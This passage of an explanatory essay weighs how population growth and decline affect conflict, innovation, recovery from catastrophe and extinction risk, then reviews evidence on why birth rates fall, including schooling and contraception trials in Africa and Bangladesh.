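Brückner's earlier working paper defined a severe drought as one of the 5% largest falls in rainfall over two years. Such a drought reduced a country's population by about 1.6% as people died, had fewer children or fled abroad, and conflict then became less likely. Because drought also makes people poorer, he used smaller changes in rainfall and the world prices of each country's exports to estimate the effect of income separately. More people led to more conflicts over territory in particular. The effect of population was larger in ethnically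 divided countries and close to zero in those with a federal government.

The estimates are fragile. In the working paper, a 1% larger population raised the chance of being in conflict by 1.2 percentage points in one version and 6.6 in another that allowed for separate trends in each country. When Brückner counted the driest 15% of cases as droughts instead of the driest 5%, the effect disappeared. For wars with at least 1,000 deaths a year, the estimated effect was a third as large and not statistically significant. Famine may also reduce fighting directly, since rebels need food. His tests found no sign of this, but such tests are weak when the instruments predict population only loosely.

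Brückner's figure describes what happens when a famine suddenly removes people, and gradual growth can't have the same effect. The population of sub-Saharan Africa nearly doubled over the years he studied. If each 1% of growth had raised the chance that a typical country was in conflict by 1.2 percentage points, that chance would have risen by more than 70 points. No rise close to that size occurred.

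### How much conflict rises with population

The same problem appears when the estimates are converted to elasticities. The average country in the study by Acemoglu and colleagues spent about 1.2 years of the 1980s in civil war, and a 1% larger population added about 0.06 years, or 5%. At that elasticity of 5, doubling the average country's population would multiply its time at war by 32, to an impossible 38 years per decade.

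Ordinary comparisons between countries suggest much smaller elasticities. In Fearon and Laitin's data, the elasticity of civil war onset with respect to population is about 0.3, and Collier and Hoeffler's estimate is higher but still below 1. Raleigh and Hegre (2009) examine why larger countries have more conflict in *Population Size, Concentration, and Civil War*. Part of the reason may be that civil wars are often defined by a fixed number of deaths, and 1,000 deaths is a much smaller share of Nigeria's population than of Gabon's. These comparisons do not prove cause and effect, and a war that reduces the population would bias the estimates downwards. Still, for a poor country with little spare land, an elasticity between 0 and 1 is more plausible than 5. At 0.3, a country whose population doubled would have a 23% higher chance of civil war, and at 1 the chance would double. For a rich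 country the elasticity is probably close to zero.

### Fewer young people, more conflicts

Falling birth rates allow a check on the youth bulge theory. People aged 15 to 24 made up about 29% of the world's adults in 1980 and about 20% in 2024. If each percentage-point drop lowers the risk of conflict by 4%, conflict should have become about 30% less likely. In 2001 the political scientist Samuel Huntington predicted that the youth bulge in Muslim countries would fade as birth rates fell. GSDRC's *The Demographics of Political Violence*, a research summary for aid agencies, forecast that youth bulges would matter less within a decade.

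The Uppsala programme counted just over 30 conflicts involving a state in 2010 and 61 in 2024, the most up to that year since its records begin in 1946. The 2024 conflicts killed about 129,000 people in battle that year. That is 1.6 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, compared with more than 20 in 1950, during the Korean War, when the world's population was less than a third of today's.

A world average can mislead because young people are not spread evenly across regions. Africa had 28 of the 61 conflicts, more than any other region, and about a third of adults in sub-Saharan Africa are still between 15 and 24. The better test is whether violence falls within a country as its youth share falls. Weber (2019), in *Age structure and political violence*, found that deaths from terrorism and internal conflict generally followed this pattern in 183 countries between 1996 and 2015. The research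 institute swisspeace points out that age cannot explain why one country has a war and another with a similar age structure does not.

War may also keep a country's population young. Rustad, Østby and Urdal (2017), in *Conflicts and the Demographic Transition*, show that African countries with conflicts reach the demographic transition later than those without. Some of the association between young populations and war is therefore probably due to war's effect on age structure.

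Ageing has not prevented war elsewhere. In Myanmar, where young people make up a little over a fifth of adults, a civil war has continued since the army took power in 2021. The deadliest war of 2024, with roughly 76,000 battle deaths, was between Russia and Ukraine, where the median age is about 40. A smaller youth share probably makes a rebellion less likely, but it does little to stop a government from invading its neighbour.

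### Wars between states

There is much less evidence that population growth causes wars between countries. Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect of population growth on external wars, but the political scientists Jaroslav Tir and Paul Diehl found in 1998 that it made some forms of military conflict more likely, especially for poor countries.

A population's age is less directly linked to wars between states than to rebellions. Deborah Jordan Brooks and three colleagues argue that young societies are prone to war and that old ones are the most peaceful. But according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review 126*, the risk of conflict between states in their data for 1960 to 2001 did not peak in the very youngest societies.

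Nazi Germany and imperial Japan both justified conquest by claiming that they needed more land for their people. After 1945 both had less territory than before, and both became richer than they had ever been. Japan's population passed 100 million in 1967, about 27 million more than in 1940. The belief in overpopulation helped to justify the war, but conquest was not the only way to solve the shortage it described.

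Countries rarely fight over water. Aaron Wolf of Oregon State University and colleagues recorded 1,831 dealings between states over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999. Two thirds were cooperative, and none was a formal war over water.

Wars between major powers have been too rare for anyone to estimate their elasticity with respect to population. Both world wars happened when the world population was below 2.5 billion, and there have been none in the eight decades since, while the population more than tripled. Nuclear weapons, trade and alliances also changed over that period, so the record doesn't rule out an effect of population, but it makes a strong one seem unlikely.

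### From regional war to global catastrophe

A civil war can kill enough people to count as a global disaster, but only in a very large country. The Taiping Rebellion killed perhaps 20 million people, about 1.6% of humanity at the time. The same share today would be more than 130 million. China then held about a third of the world's people, while India and China, the two largest countries now, each hold less than a fifth. Young people make up under a quarter of adults in India and about an eighth in China.

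The countries where growth is most likely to feed civil conflict are smaller than China. If a war killed the same share of Nigerians as the Taiping Rebellion did of Chinese people, about 5%, 11 million people would die. That would be among the worst disasters in Africa's history, but it would kill about 0.14% of humanity.

Researchers led by Lili Xia of Rutgers University estimated in 2022 that a large nuclear war between India and Pakistan could cause more than 2 billion deaths, mostly from hunger, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far away. Pakistan's population is growing, about a third of its adults are between 15 and 24, and the country depends heavily on the Indus, which flows through India first. In April 2025 India suspended the treaty that shares the river's water, and in May the two countries exchanged air and missile strikes. India was responding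 to an attack by gunmen on tourists in Kashmir, not to a water shortage.

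## What a larger population protects against

Population growth could leave the world richer and better able to cope with disasters. If each person has some chance of discovering something useful, a larger population makes more discoveries, and everyone can use all of them. Economists call ideas non-rival because one person's use doesn't leave less for others, as drawing water from an aquifer does. A builder in Lagos can use Pythagoras's theorem to mark out a right angle without taking it away from a builder in Lima.

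### Population and discovery before modern times

The economist Michael Kremer tested this idea in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993). He assumed that technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people and, like Malthus, that until recently population rose to whatever number the technology of the time could feed. Together these assumptions imply that larger populations grow faster, which was true for most of history. Two thousand years ago the world had about 200 million people, and growth was well below 0.1% a year. In the 1960s it had more than 3 billion, and growth was about 2%. The pattern then ended as birth rates fell.

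Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa. If more people make more inventions, the larger landmasses should have advanced faster. In 1500, Eurasia and Africa had about 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. Tasmanians had lost some of their ancestors' technology, and the population of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. The ranking fits the theory, but it covers only five places, and Eurasia also had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate.

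### What happens to growth when population falls

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, worked out what the same reasoning implies for a shrinking population. In the simplest version of his model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, and income per person rises with knowledge. If the population falls at a steady rate η, income per person eventually levels off at

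y* = y₀ × e^(g/η)

where y₀ is income today and g is its growth rate today. Suppose income is growing by 1% a year and the population starts to fall by 1% a year. After 70 years the population has halved, so growth is down to 0.5%, and after 140 years it is down to 0.25%. Income per person never rises above e¹, or about 2.7 times its starting level. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, in which living standards stagnate while the population dwindles. With a constant population, the same model gives 1% growth for ever.

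Discoveries also seem to be getting harder to make, and when Jones allows for this, income levels off only 60–90% above today's. With one of his sets of parameters, the formula becomes

y* = y₀ × (1 + 3g/η)^(1/3)

which gives 4^(1/3), or about 59% more than today. A constant population would reach that level after a century and go on getting richer, though more and more slowly. The gap opens gradually. After 60 years the shrinking population would be 33% richer than at the start and the constant one 41% richer, although the first would have lost 45% of its people.

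Jones also lets parents choose how many children to have. They don't consider the ideas their children may give to everyone else, so they have fewer than would be best for society. A government could correct this, but only if it acted early enough. As knowledge accumulates and the population falls, each new person adds proportionally less to that knowledge. Once productivity growth has dropped below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy in the model leads to the Empty Planet.

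Jones does not offer this as a forecast, and he notes that artificial intelligence, which already does some research, could keep ideas coming with fewer people. Countries can also put a larger share of their people into research. In another 2022 paper, Jones attributed only about 0.3 percentage points of the United States' 2% yearly growth in income per person to population growth, and more than twice as much to the rising share of people who do research. If that share rose from 1% to 6% over 90 years while the population fell by 1% a year, there would still be about 2.5 times as many researchers at the end as at the start.

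### Ageing countries that kept growing

Birth rates have fallen for seventy years while most countries have become richer. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, argue that the fall helped make them richer, because companies short of young workers invest in labour-saving technology. According to NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 was associated with about 26% more output per working-age adult in 2020. Across 722 local labour markets in the United States, one fewer birth per 100 people in 1940 was associated with about 16% more wage growth between 1960 and 2020. The researchers found no significant link between birth rates and total output.

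The Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026) reports a comparison of countries' losses in the Second World War, meant to separate the effect of having fewer people from that of having fewer young people. Countries that lost more soldiers, who were mostly young men, later had higher income per person, while those that lost more civilians had lower income. The civilian result is what Jones's theory would predict for a smaller population, but the countries that lost the most civilians also suffered some of the worst destruction.

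The economics blogger Noah Smith is not convinced. He notes that the comparison between countries loses statistical significance once the researchers control for education, urbanisation and region, and that their estimate for total output is too imprecise to rule out a loss. In the United States, talented people moved to cities such as Boston and San Francisco after 1970, which could explain the faster wage growth there. Smith also quotes the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who warns that past birth rates are a poor guide to the very low ones now appearing. About 40% of a population remains after a century at 1.56 children per woman, but only 3.5% at 0.75.

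Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, thinks gradual population decline, with a fertility rate between 1.5 and 2, would be better for human welfare than fertility above replacement, according to O'Sullivan's *Two prominent economists talk up population decline*, written for the Overpopulation Project. Turner notes that Japan's income per person has recently grown faster than Britain's, although Japan has 4 million fewer people than in 2000.

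These replies show that a country can age and shrink without becoming poorer. They are weaker evidence about a shrinking world, because Japan has less than 2% of the world's people and can use inventions made by the rest. If every country shrank at once, none could borrow ideas from a growing one.

### How quickly numbers would fall

In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears follow the UN's medium scenario to 2100 and then assume every country moves to the same low fertility rate. At a rate of 1.66, each generation is 81% as large as the one before. The world now has more than 130 million births a year.

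| Births per woman | Region near this rate in 2023 | Size of each generation relative to the last | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 88% | 2495 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 81% | 2345 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 73% | 2275 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 59% | 2240 | 2280 |

At 1.66 births per woman, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. Geruso and Spears point out that the world last had only 10 million births a year around 800 BC. A future population with that many births would be larger than the population then, because most people now live to old age. With a life expectancy of 85 and the population shrinking at this rate, it would be about 1.2 billion, roughly the same as in 1850. It would fall to 10 million around the year 3100, or around 2600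 with 1.2 births per woman.

The population would become that small only if fertility stayed low in every large group for centuries. Some groups, such as the Amish, have many more children than average and could eventually outnumber everyone else. Geruso and Spears doubt this will stop the decline soon, because birth rates in such groups are also falling and some of the children leave. They cite an estimate that such a group would need about seven centuries to change the world's population much. But at 1.66 children per woman, the population would still be well above 10 million by then.

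Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, get a much earlier extinction date, 2394. They assume that the number of young children per adult of childbearing age keeps falling by 7.5% every five years, as it did between 2019 and 2024. After a century the ratio would be about a fifth of today's, equivalent to roughly half a child per woman worldwide, and still falling. The date depends on a five-year trend continuing for centuries, which there is little reason to expect.

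### Paying for protection

Geruso and Spears are more worried about a small population facing a disaster that a larger one could have prevented than about the population dwindling to zero. Deflecting an asteroid costs the same however many people it would kill. If incomes are equal, a 0.1% tax on 10 billion people raises twice as much as a 50% tax on 10 million.

NASA's DART mission, which changed the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022, cost about $325 million. That is 4 cents for each person alive now, or about $33 each in a population of 10 million. Deflecting a larger asteroid would cost more, but a population of 10 million may have more trouble finding enough engineers who know how to build the spacecraft than paying for it. Geruso and Spears make the same point about mRNA vaccines, which depend on many narrow specialists.

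The natural disasters in this argument are also very unlikely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that all natural hazards together would end humanity's long-term potential at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Even if a smaller population were twice as vulnerable, the risk would rise by only another 1 in 10,000 per century.

### Surviving a catastrophe

People who rank ways of reducing catastrophic risk often reply that population size has a negligible effect on recovery. They accept that a nuclear war would leave more survivors if more people were alive beforehand. But governments could protect as many people far more cheaply with refuges, or with foods that need little sunlight, than by raising birth rates. Children born now would also grow up too late to help with dangers in the next two decades. It is unclear whether a larger population helps in a pandemic,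 since it spreads more disease but may also contain more people who are immune.

The argument about cost is convincing, but the existence of cheaper alternatives does not show that population has a negligible effect. A rough calculation can test whether it does. Suppose that humanity recovers if at least 10,000 people survive a catastrophe, and that the surviving share is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten between everyone and one person in 100 million.

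| Population before the catastrophe | Share that must survive | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10.3 billion | 1 in 1,030,000 | 75% |
| 8.2 billion | 1 in 820,000 | 74% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 63% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 38% |

The assumptions are arbitrary and probably too pessimistic, but the differences between the rows are informative. The sceptics are right about this century, because growth to the UN's peak changes the chance by only about one percentage point. Their argument fails for a world of 10 million people, where the chance is half as high. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez judged in 2020 that extinction would be fairly unlikely even if a catastrophe killed 99.99% of people. The same death rate would leave about 820,000 survivors today, but only 1,000 in a world of 10 million.

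Extra people help less if the catastrophe destroys harvests. If a nuclear winter left enough food for 2 billion people, at most 2 billion would survive, whether the population beforehand was 8.2 or 10.3 billion. With the larger population, 2.1 billion more people would die and the number of survivors would be the same. Where people live matters too, since a remote island with its own food supply could do more for recovery than another billion people in the countries at war.

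### What preventing extinction is worth

Long-run population decline also changes the case for reducing extinction risk. People usually make that case by multiplying a small reduction in the risk by the number of people who could live in the future. The philosopher William MacAskill, for example, imagines a population of 10 billion lasting 500 million years, or about 5 × 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 50 billion lives on average.

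The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this counts how many people the Earth could hold rather than how many are likely to be born. If Geruso and Spears are right that fewer than 30 billion births remain, the same cut in risk would save at most 30,000 lives on average. Thorstad concludes that raising the future population could matter at least as much as preventing extinction. Wars and famines that permanently reduced the number of births would also matter more by comparison.

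Even a small chance of a stable population could account for most of the expected number of future lives. Geruso and Spears cite one forecast that gives a 10% chance that global fertility does not stay below replacement until 2300, and a 10% chance of 5 × 10¹⁶ lives still averages 5 × 10¹⁵. But Thorstad objects that such estimates leave out every other danger. If humanity runs a 1% risk of extinction each century, 10 billion people per century add up to only about a trillion future lives. A 10% chance of a trillion and a 90% chance of 30 billion average about 130 billion, so a one-in-a-million cut in risk is worth about 130,000 lives. That is a strong reason to prevent extinction, but it is about 400,000 times weaker than MacAskill's figure implies. All these sums also assume that it is good to bring more happy people into existence, which some philosophers deny.

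### Before and after the peak

Over the next sixty years, population growth probably adds slightly to catastrophic risk on balance. The extra ideas that a larger population produces take a long time to raise incomes. In the version of Jones's model where discoveries get harder, growth from 8.2 to 10.3 billion people would make income per person about 3% higher than with a constant population, an elasticity of about 0.1. Over a similar period, the same growth could raise the chance of a serious pandemic from 64% to about 69%, and the risk of hunger and civil war would rise in the countries that grow fastest. A 3% gain would be worth several trillion dollars a year, far more than better pandemic defences would cost. Governments could therefore avoid the extra risk, but only if they spend some of the gain on prevention.

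After the peak, the balance probably shifts slowly in favour of a larger population. If income per person is growing by 1% a year in 2100 and fertility settles at 1.66, by 2400 there would be about 1.6 billion people, each roughly 70% richer than in 2100. In a stable population of 10 billion, each person would be about 115% richer. The smaller population would have about an eighth of the total output to spend on preventing disasters. It would also have far fewer people clearing forests and keeping livestock, so new diseases would probably emerge less often. For those first few centuries, the net effect on risk could go either way.

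A population in the tens of millions would clearly be more vulnerable to catastrophe than one in the billions. Governments would have centuries to raise birth rates before the population fell that far, but they have no successful example to copy. Geruso and Spears count 27 countries where the average number of children women have over their lives has fallen below 1.9, and it has not since risen above 2 in any of them.

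## Why birth rates fall, and what schooling has to do with it

Researchers still disagree about why birth rates fell. That makes the population peak harder to predict, since its date depends largely on how fast birth rates fall in countries such as Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If schooling itself leads women to have fewer children, a country that teaches more girls today will have a smaller population in fifty years than it otherwise would. But if schooled women have fewer children mostly because they come from richer families, new schools will make much less difference.

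### The demographic transition

In the demographic transition, death rates fall first and birth rates follow. Before modern medicine, a typical country had about 40 births and nearly 40 deaths a year per thousand people, so its population hardly grew. If deaths fell to 15 while births stayed at 40, the population grew by 2.5% a year and doubled in 28 years. Growth slowed only when births fell too, often decades later.

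Birth rates have fallen faster in countries where the decline began later. According to Our World in Data, the United Kingdom took 95 years to go from more than six births per woman to fewer than three, and Iran took ten. In *Reduced fertility from better access to contraception may not improve women’s health* (2021), the University of Michigan economist David Lam reports that women in each of nine large Asian and Latin American countries had around six children or more in 1960 and about two in 2019. China's rate dropped from 5.7 in 1970 to 2.6 in 1980, before the one-child policy could have had much effect. Thailand's fell from 5.6 to 2.1 between 1970 and 1990 without any such policy.

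### How each cause would work

Lower child mortality is the oldest explanation for falling birth rates. Parents who want four surviving children need six births if a third of children die, and about 4.2 if one in twenty does. Births fall in this example, but the same number of children grow up, so the population grows as fast as before. Parents who fear losing a child may have an extra one in case that happens. Lower mortality would then also reduce the number of children who grow up, because fewer parents would have the extra child.

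*A Cohort Perspective on Latin America's Fertility Transition* (Calles and Vogl, 2026) follows women born between the 1920s and the 1970s in 17 countries, region by region. The number of children they bore fell one-for-one with mortality. If that means one fewer birth for each death avoided, falling mortality explains much of the drop in births but little of the drop in surviving children.

Schooling could lower birth rates in several ways. A girl who stays in school usually marries later, and afterwards she may earn more, so she would give up more income by staying home with children. She may know more about contraception or have more say in her marriage. Educated parents may also prefer to have two children they can keep in school rather than five they can't. Lam's earlier research in Brazil supports this last explanation. Women with eight years of schooling had fewer children than women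 with four years or none, and their children were much healthier and better educated, but the women were no more likely to have jobs.

Contraception lets couples avoid births they don't want, so it can lower fertility only to the extent that people are having more children, or having them sooner, than they want.

A seven-year-old on a farm can herd goats, fetch water and weed, but in a city the same child brings in nothing and needs school fees and a place to sleep. City jobs are also harder to combine with a baby than field work near home. In rich countries, the conflict between work and family has become central to the economics of fertility. Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Fertility*, find that family policy, fathers who share the work, favourable social norms and flexible jobs ease it. The economist Claudia Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, puts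 more weight on a mismatch between the sexes, in which women gain more than men from giving up traditional roles. Some women with careers have no children because they doubt that a husband would change, and others wait too long.

Norms can change family size even where incomes and costs stay the same. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, conclude that adults in rich countries now give parenthood a lower priority, as expectations about work, leisure and raising children have changed. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, the journalist Derek Thompson cites a national survey in China showing that the share of young women who want no children rose from about 5% in 2012 to 47% in 2023. Answers to such questions can shift faster than behaviour, but a change that large is hard to explain by incomes or schooling alone.

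These causes overlap, and their importance varies by country and period. In a review of the research, Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi write that no single factor explains every country's transition, or even one country's transition from start to finish.

### Measuring the effect of schooling

Before adjusting for other factors, women with more schooling have far fewer children than women with less. In Nigeria's 2018 Demographic and Health Survey, women who had never been to school would have 6.7 children on average at the birth rates of the time, and women who had gone beyond secondary school would have 3.4. In Kenya in 2022, the figures were 6.3 and 2.8. In censuses from 36 developing countries, mothers with more schooling also have fewer children, according to *Development Policies when Accounting for the Extensive Margin of Fertility*, although childlessness is most common among the least and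 the most educated women.

If women educated beyond secondary school have had about 15 years of schooling in total, the Nigerian gap is 0.22 fewer births for each year of school. That figure overstates the effect of an extra year. Girls who stay in school tend to have richer parents who live nearer to towns, and they would probably have had fewer children anyway. Pregnancy also ends many girls' schooling, so part of the gap comes from births cutting education short.

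Comparing schooled and unschooled neighbours can also understate how much schooling lowers birth rates. If a village's first schoolgirls marry late and have three children, their unschooled sisters may copy them. Schooling has then lowered births in both groups, but the gap between them reflects only part of the change.

Osili and Long (2008), in *Does female schooling reduce fertility?*, got around some of these problems with a reform that no family chose. In 1976 Nigeria introduced free primary education nationwide and built more classrooms in some regions than in others. Girls of primary age benefited, while women a few years older had missed their chance. The researchers compared how much schooling and early births changed between the two age groups in regions where the programme was large, and did the same where it was small. The effect of one year of school is then

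effect = extra change in births / extra change in years of schooling

Suppose that births before age 25 fell by 0.5 per woman in the regions with many new classrooms and by 0.2 elsewhere, while schooling rose by 2 years in those regions and by 0.5 years elsewhere. Dividing the 0.3 difference in births by the 1.5-year difference in schooling gives 0.2 fewer births per year of school. Osili and Long estimate 0.26 fewer births before age 25 per year of school.

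So the causal estimate is at least as large as the raw gap per year of schooling, even though the raw gap counts births over a whole lifetime. The method assumes that births would otherwise have changed equally in all regions, which is uncertain because Nigeria's north and south differ so much. The estimate also can't hold for every year of school. At that rate, six years of primary school would mean about 1.6 fewer births, more than half the number many unschooled Nigerian women have by 25.

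*Education, HIV, and Early Fertility* (Duflo, Dupas and Kremer, 2015) reports a randomised trial in western Kenya that avoided the problem of differing regions. It covered 328 primary schools and about 19,000 pupils, most of them around 13 years old. Pupils in some of the schools, chosen at random, received free uniforms, which families otherwise had to buy. After three years, about 16% of the girls in those schools had dropped out, compared with 19% in ordinary schools, and about 13% had begun having children, compared with 16%.

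The girls caught no fewer sexually transmitted infections over the trial's seven years, so they probably avoided pregnancy without having much less unprotected sex overall. The uniforms did less to prevent pregnancy when schools also taught the government's HIV lessons, which stressed abstinence until marriage.

The same three economists later gave secondary-school scholarships to randomly chosen teenagers in Ghana who had won a place but could not pay the fees. More than a decade later, the women who had received scholarships still had fewer children than those who had not.

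Other studies found that extra schooling delays births without reducing their number. In the 1960s Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, one municipality at a time. Karin Monstad, Carol Propper and Kjell Salvanes found that women affected by the reform had fewer births in their teens and more in their twenties and later, but just as many children in the end. Justin McCrary and Heather Royer compared American women born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. Those born just after it are the oldest in their class and tend to leave with slightly less education, but this made little difference to whether they became mothers. Similar reforms in continental Europe did not lower the number of children either, though one in England did.

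In Malawi, Sarah Baird, Craig McIntosh and Berk Özler tested cash payments to teenage girls. Girls paid without conditions had fewer pregnancies while the payments lasted, but the difference had disappeared two years after they ended. Girls who had already dropped out of school and were paid only if they returned had a lasting drop in births.

These results are consistent with each other if schooling lowers fertility most where leaving school leads quickly to marriage and a first baby. In Norway, a ninth year of school prevented few girls from having six children. The question that matters most for the peak is how many children African women with more schooling have over their lifetimes. The evidence on this is the thinnest because the trials began too recently to observe it.

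Even a pure delay slows population growth while fertility is high. The growth rate is roughly

growth rate = ln(R) / T

where R is the number of daughters each woman raises to adulthood and T is the mothers' average age when they give birth. With R at 2 and T at 27, the population grows by 2.6% a year. If women have the same number of daughters three years later, it grows by 2.3%, and after sixty years it is about 14% smaller than it would have been.

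### Contraception in Bangladesh and Burkina Faso

The best evidence that family planning lowers births comes from Matlab, a poor rural district of Bangladesh. In October 1977 a research centre began sending health workers to visit married women in 70 of 149 villages there about every two weeks. The workers offered pills, condoms, foam tablets and injections, and dealt with side effects. They were local married women, usually from influential families, who used contraception themselves. In the other villages, women had to travel to an ordinary government clinic.

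The researchers chose neighbouring blocks of villages rather than picking villages at random, so Joshi and Schultz (2007), in *Family Planning as an Investment in Development*, checked whether the two areas had differed from the start. Fertility in the programme villages was already 8% lower in 1976–77, and it was 25% lower in 1978–79. The programme therefore accounts for a drop of about 18%. They also used censuses to count children under five for each woman of childbearing age. The average was 0.81 in 1974. By 1982 it had fallen by 0.14 more in the programme villages than elsewhere, and most of that difference remained in 1996.

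Lam, summarising a later study, puts the effect of the home visits at 0.5 to 0.7 fewer births per woman over a lifetime. Over roughly the same period, fertility in Matlab as a whole fell from more than six births per woman to 3.2, so the visits account for perhaps a fifth of the decline.

An earlier project in the same district had failed. Between 1975 and 1977 elderly village midwives, most of them unable to read, handed out pills and condoms without any training in side effects. Contraceptive use rose from 1% of couples to 18% within three months, but was back to its starting level after a year. The later programme succeeded partly because women had someone to turn to when a method made them ill. It also included some health care from the start and later added more, such as vaccination and treatment for diarrhoea. *Health Transitions and the Rise of Modern Contraceptive Prevalence* argues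 that accounts of Matlab give this care too little credit. If fewer children died, some of the drop in births may have been due to that rather than to the pills.

In Burkina Faso, by contrast, free contraception made no difference to birth rates. *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility* (Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 14,545 rural households. Women living near 50 health centres, chosen at random, received vouchers for free contraception, and women near another 50 received a 10% discount. The vouchers lasted three years, and 70% of the women offered free contraception accepted them. The trial was large enough to rule out even a modest effect.

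The researchers tested several reasons why free contraception might fail. Some villages held debates about large families or watched a film on the subject. Others received information about child mortality, because about half the participants wrongly thought it was as high as when their mothers had children. None of this changed birth rates, with or without the vouchers.

J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, reports in *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso* that 92% of participants hoped for another child and many wanted six, while national fertility was 4.8 births per woman. The summary also reports that 40% of the women had an unmet need for contraception, which usually means that they wanted to delay or stop having children but used no method. Free contraception did not reduce births even among women who had said they could not afford it.

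In Bangladesh, by contrast, a national survey in 1975 found that women wanted about four children on average but were having more than six. Many wanted smaller families but lacked a method they trusted. This difference in demand probably explains most of the contrast between the two results, but the programmes also differed. In Matlab a familiar visitor came to the door every fortnight, which mattered because custom kept many women close to home. In Burkina Faso 31% of the women were already using modern contraception when the trial began, and the comparison group could still buy it at a low price. That trial therefore shows the effect of making cheap contraception free, but can't show what would happen if clinics ran out of it.

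*Contraceptive Access and Fertility* (2014) reports a trial in Zambia in which women with better access to contraception used more of it and tried more methods, but had as many children as the comparison group in both the short and the long run. Some may have used it to space their births. A health ministry that judges its program by how many women use contraception could therefore report success even if population growth has not slowed.

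### Why African fertility decline stalled

In the 1990s many demographers expected fertility in Africa to fall as it had in Asia and Latin America. Kenya's fertility rate fell from 6.7 births per woman in 1989 to 4.7 in 1998, but was 4.9 in the next survey, in 2003. Nigeria's rate was 5.7 in both 2003 and 2008, and the decline slowed or stopped in several other countries at around the same time. The United Nations raised its projections for the region as a result.

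In a 2019 paper, Endale Kebede, Anne Goujon and Wolfgang Lutz, demographers in Vienna, traced part of the late-1990s stall in Africa's fertility decline to earlier disruptions in girls' schooling. In the late 1970s and the 1980s many African economies collapsed, and governments cut school budgets or charged fees. The share of girls in school stopped rising in some countries and fell in others. A girl who should have started school in 1983 was about 22 in 1998, the age when African women have the most children. The stall therefore appeared as the women who had missed school were becoming mothers.

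The three researchers combined surveys from 18 countries, covering more than two million births to about 670,000 women born between 1950 and 1995. Women with little schooling had more children, and their birth rates rose more when conditions were bad around 2000. The researchers calculated that if girls' education had kept improving at its earlier pace, fertility in 2010 would have been up to half a child per woman lower. About 13 million fewer children would have been born between 1995 and 2010, roughly 3% of all births in sub-Saharan Africa in those years.

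The calculation treats the whole difference in births between women with more and less schooling as an effect of schooling. If family wealth accounts for half of that difference, the missing school years explain about half as many births as calculated. The timing is still persuasive, because the girls missed school for reasons unrelated to how many children they wanted.

Around 2000, donors also moved money from family planning to HIV, and AIDS raised child mortality in countries such as Kenya. Some stalls may instead be survey errors. Interviewers have to ask many extra questions about children under five, and some avoid these by recording a birth as earlier than it was. This makes recent fertility look too low, so if interviewers did it more in one survey than in the next, fertility can seem to stall when it is still falling. The demographer Bruno Schoumaker has found signs that some reported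 stalls arose this way and that others were real.

Fertility has since started falling again. The table gives births per woman in Demographic and Health Surveys.

| Country | 2003–2007 | 2010–2018 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 5.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 6.3 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Ghana | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Kenya | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Nigeria | 5.7 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
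| Tanzania | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

Burkina Faso's fertility rate fell by 1.6 births per woman in eleven years, faster than Bangladesh's did in the 1970s and early 1980s. Fighting kept interviewers out of some areas in 2021, and birth rates may be higher there, so the true fall could be smaller. Even so, fertility was dropping quickly while free contraception made no difference to it. Dupas and colleagues concluded that economic conditions shape fertility more than access to family planning does.

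The UN's fertility estimates are higher than survey results in some countries and lower in others. Its 2024 edition put fertility in the Democratic Republic of the Congo at about 6 births per woman in 2023, half a birth above the survey. For Nigeria it gave about 4.5, below the survey's 4.8, although the survey figure is an average over the three years before the interviews. In a country of more than 100 million people, most of them under 18, an error of half a birth per woman makes a large difference to the projected population by the 2080s.

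### Where births are falling now

The recent fall in birth rates has been largest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, according to *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026). This suggests that rising education among women is not the main cause. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think global fertility probably dropped below replacement level in 2026. In a separate essay, Fernández-Villaverde concludes that this brings the population peak forward to around 2055.

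The claim about replacement is fairly close to the United Nations' position. The UN's 2024 figure was 2.25 births per woman, and a small further drop would bring it to replacement level. The two sides disagree much more about what happens next.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950. It splits each country's record into a part that follows a worldwide pattern and a separate national trend. The worldwide part peaked in 1978 and has declined since. They attribute today's falling births to the national trends, of which 219 point downwards and none is levelling off. The split depends on the model. When 93% of countries have downward national trends, it's reasonable to suspect a shared cause that the worldwide part missed. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), suggested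 that birth control explains the 1978 peak, with delays because it has often been harder to get than it looks.

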